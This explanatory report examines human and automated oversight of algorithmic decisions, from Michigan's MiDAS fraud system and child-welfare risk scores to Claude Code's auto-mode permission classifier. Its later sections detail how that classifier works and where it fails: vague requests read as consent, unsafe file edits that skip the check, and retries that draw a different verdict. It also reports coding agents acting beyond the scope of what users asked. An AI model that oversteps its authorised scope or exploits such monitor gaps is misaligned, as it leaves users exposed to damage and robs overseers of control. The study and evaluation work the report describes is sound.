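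Courts can make the same mistake. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, which estimate a defendant's risk of rearrest, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

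Green would therefore move the main check from the individual case to the decision to adopt a system. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that it is reliable and suits the decision, and that the proposed reviewers improve the results. The agency could use the system only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For decisions that need little discretion, a well-tested algorithm could decide most cases by itself, because too much human involvement might make the decisions worse.

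*Better together*, a legal article on the EU AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as error rates. A claimant may reasonably want to explain a missed deadline to a person, even one who makes as many mistakes as the software. Accountability is a weaker argument for oversight, since the Detroit detective had to answer for a system that other people chose.

*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, accepts that oversight can work but argues that the law should require proof. In its authors' experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Like Green, the article calls for evidence about the actual reviewers. The AI Act itself relies more on awareness, although a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still be subject to it. The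 Act explicitly mentions automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that choice.

### A hotline whose staff corrected wrong scores

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The score used county records to predict outcomes such as a child's removal from home. Staff then decided whether to send a social worker to investigate. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

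For more than a year, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

Staff overrode the software by not investigating 34% of all the cases it flagged as mandatory, and 43% of those it flagged by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls that should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls, so staff were often right to investigate them.

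The staff used the tool without following it blindly. Among cases that deserved a mandatory flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%.

The result is limited because a "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the software should have displayed, and even a correct score can misjudge a child's risk. Most of the errors were also small. Staff investigated more than half of the mistakenly flagged cases, but that share doesn't measure how often they missed the error, because something the caller said may have justified a visit.

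De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff heard the call and could open the original records, which the fault had not affected. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Nobody knows whether staff hired after 2016, who never worked without a score, would do as well.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals who had no such extra information. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" kind could use gender and nationality, and strongly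 favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind could use neither.

In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group had no AI, one had the fair AI and one had the generic AI. The researchers warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the person they chose had done well.

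| Adviser | Number of participants | Effect on choices between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Participants favoured women |
| Fair AI | 474 | The preference disappeared |
| Generic AI | 477 | Participants favoured men |

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

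A recommender can evidently bias the results even when people reject nearly half of its advice, as it did here against the women and the Italians. If people's rejections have little to do with which recommendations are discriminatory, following the AI slightly more than half the time is enough to tilt the outcome towards men.

People's discriminatory preferences influenced their choices, but no more with an AI than without one. The paper's data therefore don't fully support the suggestion in its conclusion that people overrode the fair AI to suit those preferences.

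The experiment was also a hard test of human judgement because participants never met the applicants and saw only six characteristics, all of which the generic AI had already used. A real recruiter can read a CV or ask a question. The European Commission (2025), in a summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right for reviewers who have only the information the system used, but the Allegheny staff had additional information.

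### MiDAS, the Michigan fraud system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency wanted it to handle as much of the process as possible, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling from December 2020, describes the steps:

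1. MiDAS compared employers' wage reports with benefit claims and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen online contact had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS found that the claimant had committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.
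4. It demanded the money back, along with a penalty of up to four times the amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it began collection, which could include seizing tax refunds and part of the person's wages.

Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS could not assess intent and treated a failure to respond as proof. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she did not answer it. In 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, since she was no longer claiming benefits.

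Many of the discrepancies were artificial because the agency averaged wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job, and claims benefits for the next eight. Their $6,500 in wages averages $500 a week over the 13-week quarter, so they appear to have hidden $500 a week while unemployed.

Staff could also decide cases, but they applied the same "logic trees", the fixed rules the agency had written for MiDAS. A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to let examiners review the software's recommendations, but to require a manager's approval when an examiner disagreed with the software. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

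When claimants sued, CSG and the software company FAST Enterprises argued that human examiners had decided most of the cases. Green warns about this use of human oversight. The court allowed the lawsuit to continue, partly because the rules required a fraud finding when a questionnaire went unanswered, whether an examiner or the software applied them. One agency witness attributed a claimant's fraud findings to an examiner, but according to the log, the software had completed them within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

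The agency's lawyer later testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody had acted on his advice. According to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the director switched off the automatic findings around August 2015, after staff reported that the system was finding fraud too often. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Claimants won a $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

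### Did human involvement reduce the errors?

Michigan reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results separately for cases the computer decided and cases it passed to an investigator.

| | Computer decided | Investigator involved |
|---|---|---|
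| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

A more famous figure of 93% comes from an early review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, so the gap between 85% and 44% is weaker evidence for human review than it looks. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) mentions that cases with an investigator also involved contact with the claimant. A claimant's explanation may have prevented errors that an investigator alone would have made. The computer's group may also have contained more people who never answered the questionnaire, and so more findings based on a lack of response.

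The figures also exclude cases in which an investigator dropped the accusation, because the review covered only people who received a penalty. They therefore can't show how many false accusations investigators prevented. If investigators cleared many people, their miss rate could be much lower than 44%. A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant was entitled to the money. In most reversed cases, the agency had overpaid someone who had not intended to commit fraud.

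The comparison does show that involving staff was not enough, because close to half of the findings they were involved in were wrong by the state's later standards. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. Its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72% of those reversals to the averaging of wages, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. All other reasons together account for about 1,900 reversals, or 13% of the cases reviewed.

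An investigator who applied the averaging rule correctly would reach the same wrong answer as the computer, because the rule itself was faulty. Staff did more good when they reported the pattern to the director, because that stopped every automatic finding at once.

### Rejections that get only a glance

Reviewers can also divide their attention unevenly. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO report behind the regulator's March 2026 findings on more than 30 employers, examined how managers use candidate scores from recruitment software. Managers often assessed high scorers properly but were unlikely to look at low scorers' answers.

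The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager whose software labels job candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review them all, but in practice studies the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager can therefore catch a weak candidate whom the software overrated, but will hardly ever notice a strong one whom it underrated. If the employer calculated one override rate for the whole process, the careful review of green candidates would hide how little review the red ones get.

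The managers' behaviour is understandable given the volume of applications. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At six minutes each, reading them would take one recruiter 1,000 hours, or about 25 working weeks. Employers told the ICO that faster hiring was one benefit of these tools, and reading every application would remove much of that benefit.

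The ICO did not study outcomes, so its findings can't show how many good candidates the managers missed. Most employers couldn't have known the number either, because only a few regularly checked their results for bias.

### What helps a reviewer

An employer without enough time to review every candidate could spend less of it on those at the top of the ranking and more on those at the bottom. Reading 100 randomly chosen red applications would take ten hours and show roughly how often the software rejects someone worth interviewing. The other red candidates still wouldn't get a proper review, but the sample could show whether they need one.

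Time helps only if the reviewer has useful evidence to examine. The Allegheny staff could compare the score with a phone call and the original records, while participants in the European experiment could only reconsider the AI's own inputs. In the welfare example, a payroll search gives the caseworker new evidence, but a longer explanation of the risk score doesn't.

Green cites research in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Deciding first takes longer, and reviewers may become attached to a bad first answer. But it lets the organisation record how often reviewers change their decisions after seeing the score, and whether those changes are usually improvements.

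Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without harming their careers. In a lawsuit against the American health insurer Humana, patients allege that staff face discipline or dismissal if they depart from nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient needs. The court's *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025) records this as an allegation, not a finding. If it is true, the staff's formal power to overrule the tool has little practical effect.

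A milder way to influence professionals is to require extra work for one of their choices. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to leave a high-risk call uninvestigated, which made it harder to choose the option that could endanger a child. CSG's proposal for Michigan would have made it harder to clear a claimant than to accuse one. An agency that worries about wrongful suspensions should instead ask caseworkers for a written reason when they agree to suspend. Professionals will less often make the choice that requires extra work, so the agency should require it for the choice that does more damage when it is wrong.

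### What an override rate can mean

Organisations often cite how frequently their staff override a system as evidence that the oversight is real. As with a run of approvals in a log, this number is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is wrong. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones the reviewer overrides, and f the share of correct ones the reviewer overrides,

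override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

Here are three hypothetical agencies, each with 1,000 recommendations.

| | Good system, careful reviewer | Poor system, absent reviewer | Poor system, random overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| Correct ones overridden | 5 | 0 | 160 |
| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** | **20%** |
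| Wrong final decisions | 10 | 180 | 320 |

The first two agencies report the same override rate, but one makes 18 times as many wrong decisions as the other. The third appears to have the most active reviewer but has the worst results. A target for overrides would push reviewers to behave like the one at the third agency.

If the agency checked only whether past overrides were correct, it would identify the random reviewer, 80% of whose overrides were mistakes, but miss the absent reviewer, whose 20 overrides were all correct. The absent reviewer also let 180 errors through. To detect that problem, the agency would have to re-examine a random sample of the recommendations the reviewer followed.

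The agency can tell these reviewers apart more quickly by planting test cases. It mixes in cases whose right answer it already knows, gives some of them a wrong recommendation, and counts how many of those the reviewer corrects. Given 20 wrong recommendations, the careful reviewer, who catches 75% of errors, would correct about 15, and the absent one, who catches 10%, would correct about two. If the agency treated nine or more corrections as a pass, it would misjudge either reviewer less than once in 1,000 tests. But 20 cases are too few to estimate a catch rate precisely, since a reviewer who corrects 15 could have a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

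The Allegheny software fault accidentally created a test of this kind with real families. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that arranging such a trial deliberately would be unethical. Invented cases, or old cases with the names changed, avoid the problem if the software discards the decision before it can take effect.

The test also needs some correct recommendations, or a reviewer who overrides everything will get a perfect score. Reviewers should know that the agency runs tests but not which cases are tests. The planted errors should be rare enough that reviewers don't become unusually alert. An employer should plant strong candidates among the red candidates, where managers look least.

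Someone outside the team that wrote the rules should determine the correct answers to the test cases, starting from the claimant's actual weekly pay. If Michigan's agency had prepared the answers using its own wage-averaging rule, an investigator who wrongly accused a claimant of fraud would have passed the test.

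## Can another model do the checking?

Measuring a human reviewer with planted test cases is slow because a person can judge only a limited number in a day. A model can judge thousands, and fatigue does not raise its error rate. Several companies that sell coding agents now let a second model approve or refuse the agent's actions in place of the user.

The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, the automated check that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it began as a research preview for Team plan customers. By late November 2026, Anthropic had made it the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

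### Three tiers of action

Auto mode first sorts actions by type.

1. **Reading and searching.** These always run, as does anything the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. **Editing files inside the project folder.** These edits also run unchecked, on the grounds that the user can review them later in version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the files.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere go to the classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each one.

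Auto mode sets aside a user's broader rules, such as one that approves every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer and is told to err towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it gets the same material again and is told to reason before answering, and this second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage adds little computation or delay overall.

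### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations and the results its tools return.

Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had already approved a deletion. It removes the tool results so that an attacker's instructions in a web page or file never reach the classifier. This design does well on the test for informational independence, because rewording the agent's account of an action cannot change the verdict.

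The company found that adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier often cannot tell what an action will affect. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks up the running jobs and cancels abc123. The classifier doesn't receive the list, so it cannot check whether abc123 belongs to the user or even whether the agent made up the ID. Anthropic accepted this limitation but has since reduced it a little by giving the classifier the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

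### After a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After a mistaken block, the agent therefore usually has to retry once. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

Auto mode returns to manual prompts after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, any allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the session count, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

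Some sessions run overnight or on a server, with nobody to ask. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a session when it reached either limit. By September it only refused the action and let the agent continue. The change keeps a few false stops from ending a long task, but it removes the backstop from sessions nobody is watching.

### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

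| | False-stop rate, ordinary calls | Miss rate, real overreach | Miss rate, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false stops from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also reversed some correct blocks. The 17% is about nine of the 52 overreaching actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

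Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the second stage would prevent about 810 false stops and let through about one more dangerous action. A false stop only makes the agent retry, so a company that a dangerous action could badly harm might prefer to use the first stage alone. But the first stage alone would stop 8.5% of harmless actions, so an agent doing harmless work would reach the limit of 20 blocks and send the user back to clicking through prompts after about 235 actions, compared with 5,000 when both stages run.

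In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent to a specific act. A user who says "clean up the PR" wants a tidier pull request (a set of proposed changes to a project), but has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code and can erase a colleague's work. The classifier sometimes found words that resembled approval and did not check whether they covered the damage the command could do. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

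### Harm in real sessions

In real sessions from May and June 2026, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 2.4% with auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it scored 7 or higher on its severity scale. Auto mode also did better at every other level Anthropic tested.

The comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, so the percentages are hard to interpret. In a hypothetical example, manual and auto mode each have 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the rate is 2.4%. The two modes would be equally dangerous, and the gap would come entirely from how many harmless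 sessions the system flagged.

The bias could also run the other way. Auto mode lets agents work longer, so each session may contain more actions and more chances to do harm. Anthropic could largely settle this by grading a random sample of all sessions, although serious harm is probably so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

### When the request is vague

Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, whereas *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about four chores: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Some prompts name one job, while others mention only "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets. Each prompt has an answer key listing what the agent may change, and there are similar items nearby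 that it must leave alone.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe ones, a miss rate of 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones.

| | Unsafe actions | Miss rate | Safe actions | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the classifier | 91 | 70% | 69 | 32% |
| File edits that skipped it | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0% |
| All | 142 | 81% | 111 | 20% |

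More than a third of the unsafe actions never reached the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the file that listed the objects, which had the same effect. That file was inside the project folder, so auto mode treated the change as routine editing. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the check. Real projects also contain files that control live systems, and saving one of those files can be the action boundary. Version control lets a user restore the file, but it may not restore what another program deleted after reading it.

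The AmPermBench paper stresses that its 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. The benchmark uses deliberately hard tasks, tests one model in artificial environments, and relies on another Claude model to label the actions. A person who rechecked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The results do show that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users express themselves.

Agents rarely resolve the ambiguity by asking. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, tested three coding agents on 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks, with no approval step. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went further than the task required. Vagueness about the target contributed most to agents changing the wrong thing. Agents were only slightly less willing to act when told that the action would affect a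 shared or live system.

### Stating what the user allows

A checker cannot enforce a limit that nobody has mentioned. In one AmPermBench task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. A checker that approves deleting a colleague's files has arguably followed the request as written.

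Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured how many misses have this cause. They ran the AmPermBench tasks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, each with its own automatic checker, and recorded every action. Under the original requests, the checkers missed 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

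Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the results the agent had received. The researchers then added one statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only Alex's login-project files in the development area. The checkers judged the same actions again.

| | Out-of-scope actions | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-stop rate, original request | False-stop rate, scope stated |
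|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas Anthropic's second stage had reduced one while increasing the other. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, none of the 384 runs included an out-of-scope proposal. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

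Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code had slightly more misses with the stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model declined to answer any of the 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code's false stops rose from 23 to 134.

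More information helped only once the scope was clear. Nine models tested with a common procedure had a miss rate of 58% on the original requests and 62% when the tool results were added. With the scope stated, adding the results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The improvement was largest for cancelled jobs, where the command contains only a job number and the owner's name appears in an earlier result. A checker needs both the rule about whose jobs the agent may cancel and the record of who owns the job. Auto mode withholds that record to protect the classifier from hostile text.

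A checker may approve an action even when it recognises that the action lacks permission. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its reasons for approving nearly all of the 16 mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A company could prevent this error with a fixed rule that blocks any action the checker rates as poorly authorised.

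These results are close to a best case because the scope statements came from the answer key and were therefore complete and correct. Real users would sometimes forget a limit or state it wrongly. Writing good limits takes effort, and Yan's participants mostly avoided it by choosing "ask". A company could instead write the limits once for each project.

### Running the action first

Stating the scope doesn't help if the checker can't tell what a command will do. `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but it runs whatever the project's Makefile contains. A faulty or malicious Makefile could delete the source code.

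Caper, a system by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, lets the checker see the effects before they become final.

1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and holds back the output.
3. It records which files the command changed, which passwords or keys it read, and which outside addresses it tried to contact.
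4. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The median report is 0.9 kilobytes long, compared with 62.5 for the raw record. Like Hossain and colleagues' monitor, Caper collects evidence without relying on the agent's account.

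The researchers compared Caper with auto mode on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which a reasonable approach can cause harm. The second, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly damages a file. Each is paired with a safe task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe task is always a false stop.

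| | Harm, SABER | Harm, hidden damage | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Harm and false stops both fell only when Caper's own checker received a report of the observed effects. Without the report, it allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, because it treated any tool it could not inspect as a risk. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9%, but the checker still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

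The researchers produced the auto mode figures by running Claude Code with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the figures do not describe the product that Anthropic sells. Caper used the same two models, which makes the comparison of designs fairer. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, with everything else unchanged, harm fell to 10.0% on the first set and 6.9% on the second. Anthropic's own models might do better with either design.

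A trial run adds little delay for work on files. The sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command, and the checker takes a median of 3.2 seconds with or without the report. But restoring a snapshot cannot undo a sent email or payment, so Caper has to block the network during the trial. A trial of an agent that sends payments would therefore show little more than its attempt to connect. A welfare agency could run a batch of suspensions on a copy of its database and see that 500 payments would stop. That number might expose a faulty threshold, but the agency would still not know which of the 500 families were entitled to the money.

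### A tireless checker with the same gaps

A checking model can be inconsistent even though it does not tire. When Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An agent that retries a blocked action may therefore succeed because the second verdict differs from the first.

A model may also miss the same things as the agent. All three products in the November study used a checker from the same company as the agent, and in Qwen Code the same model did both jobs. When misses have a common cause, a second check removes much less risk than you would expect from its own miss rate. Using a checker from another company might help with errors that come from training, but it would not help with a limit missing from the request, because both models would read the same request. All nine models in the common procedure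 had this problem, with miss rates of 29% to 87% on the original requests, and stating the scope reduced misses for every one.

Building both models also gives a company mixed incentives. Customers notice every false stop but seldom notice a miss, and fewer interruptions are a selling point. Anthropic reports that business users in auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The company will therefore be tempted to tune its checker towards fewer false stops, as the second stage does. But it would suffer if its agent caused a publicised disaster, and Anthropic published the unflattering 17% itself. It also commissioned adversarial tests from outside firms and used some of the results to strengthen the classifier. Even so, one company chose the agent, the checker and most of the tests, which supports Willison's call for independent confirmation. The outside studies support the idea of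 using a model as a checker more than they support the current product, because their largest improvements came from giving the checker information that auto mode lacks.

### High-stakes infrastructure

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and conceded that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every request. Anthropic still starts sessions with manual approval in organisations that use its settings for American health privacy law.

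Users can follow that advice by setting fixed rules, which Claude Code applies before the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, an "ask" rule always prompts the user about the commands it names, and a "deny" rule blocks them whatever the user or the classifier decides. A user can also type "don't push until I review", but the classifier enforces that only while the message remains in the conversation. If the software condenses a long session, the instruction can disappear, as Summer Yue's may have.

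A company also needs to check who can change its rules. Its administrators can give the classifier a list of actions to block, but a developer can add a personal exception that overrides most of that list. This is like letting a trading customer raise their own credit limit. A developer's exception can't override a deny rule in the settings that administrators control.

An ask rule brings back the human reviewer, with the weaknesses reviewers showed in the experiments. A team that required approval for every push would soon recreate the stream of prompts that auto mode was meant to remove. It would do better to reserve ask rules for the few commands it could not undo, such as deleting a live database, and to show the reviewer the results of a trial run where possible.

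## What can an appeal undo after the action has taken effect?

Some wrong decisions will get past every checker, human or model, and take effect. A successful appeal can then restore a payment, cancel a debt or reopen a job application, but it cannot give back the recovery a patient might have made with earlier treatment.

### When an appeal also works as a stop

An appeal helps only people who start one, whereas a gate can also protect people who never hear of it. The decision usually stays in force during the appeal. If the welfare agency suspends a payment in March and a reviewer finds for the claimant in June, the appeal rolls back the suspension after the claimant has gone three months without the money.

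Suppose instead that the agency has to keep paying until the review ends. The same appeal can now prevent the suspension, because the reviewer can reject the suspension before it takes effect. This moves the action boundary from March to June, but only for people who appeal. Claimants also need advance notice, because if they first learn of the suspension when a payment doesn't arrive, the action boundary has already passed.

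Laws often let the agency decide whether to pause its action during a review. Under a 2019 version of Australia's social security law, on the Federal Register of Legislation, the head of the department "may" continue a payment until a review is over. For debts, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends a firmer rule, under which staff should not start or continue recovery while someone disputes the debt, unless a law expressly allows it.

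A pause also has to stop the software that collects the money. Barnold Law (2022) quotes evidence to an Australian inquiry about a woman with a brain injury who was appealing against a debt. Her record showed that recovery was on hold, but she kept getting calls demanding repayment. Staff eventually explained that a computer was making the calls and that they could not override it. The note on her record was like a rule in an agent's prompt, because nothing forced the calling system to follow it.

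### Rights to a review and an explanation

Several laws give people a right to challenge an automated decision or to find out how an organisation made it.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated and significant, where a contract or consent permits them | A person's intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | In force |
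| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Solely automated and significant | The same, plus information about the decision | In force since February 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated and significant | Meaningful information about the logic involved | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, even if a person took part | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably little use until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027 |
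| EU Platform Work Directive | Decisions about platform workers that an automated system took or supported | An explanation, and for serious decisions written reasons and a review | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decision technology | Decisions by businesses on lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare without real human involvement | An opt-out or a human appeal, and an explanation | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |

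None of these rights automatically pauses the decision. The GDPR comes closest in Article 18, which lets people who dispute the accuracy of their data restrict its use while the organisation checks it. That might prevent a second decision based on the same record, but it would not restart a payment that had already stopped. Article 22(3) also does not cover decisions that a specific law authorises, which include many welfare decisions. The authorising law must provide its own safeguards.

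It is hard to write an appeal without knowing what went wrong. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which would help someone preparing an appeal see which facts are worth disputing. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

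Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when an official made the final decision, so an agency cannot avoid it by having someone sign each refusal. But it gives people only an explanation, so they need another law to get the decision changed.

The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, is the most demanding of these laws. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can mean changing the automated system or no longer using it. This is the only law in the table that explicitly connects a single worker's complaint to stopping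 the whole system.

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Before the deadline, CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps to do so, and Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, described uncertainty about how governments would implement it. Delay weakens the directive because a courier generally cannot enforce it against a private company until national law includes it.

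California's rules normally require a business to let people opt out of an automated decision, but for most decisions the business can instead offer an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result. This lets it replace a protection available before the decision takes effect with one available afterwards. The rules don't cover government agencies.

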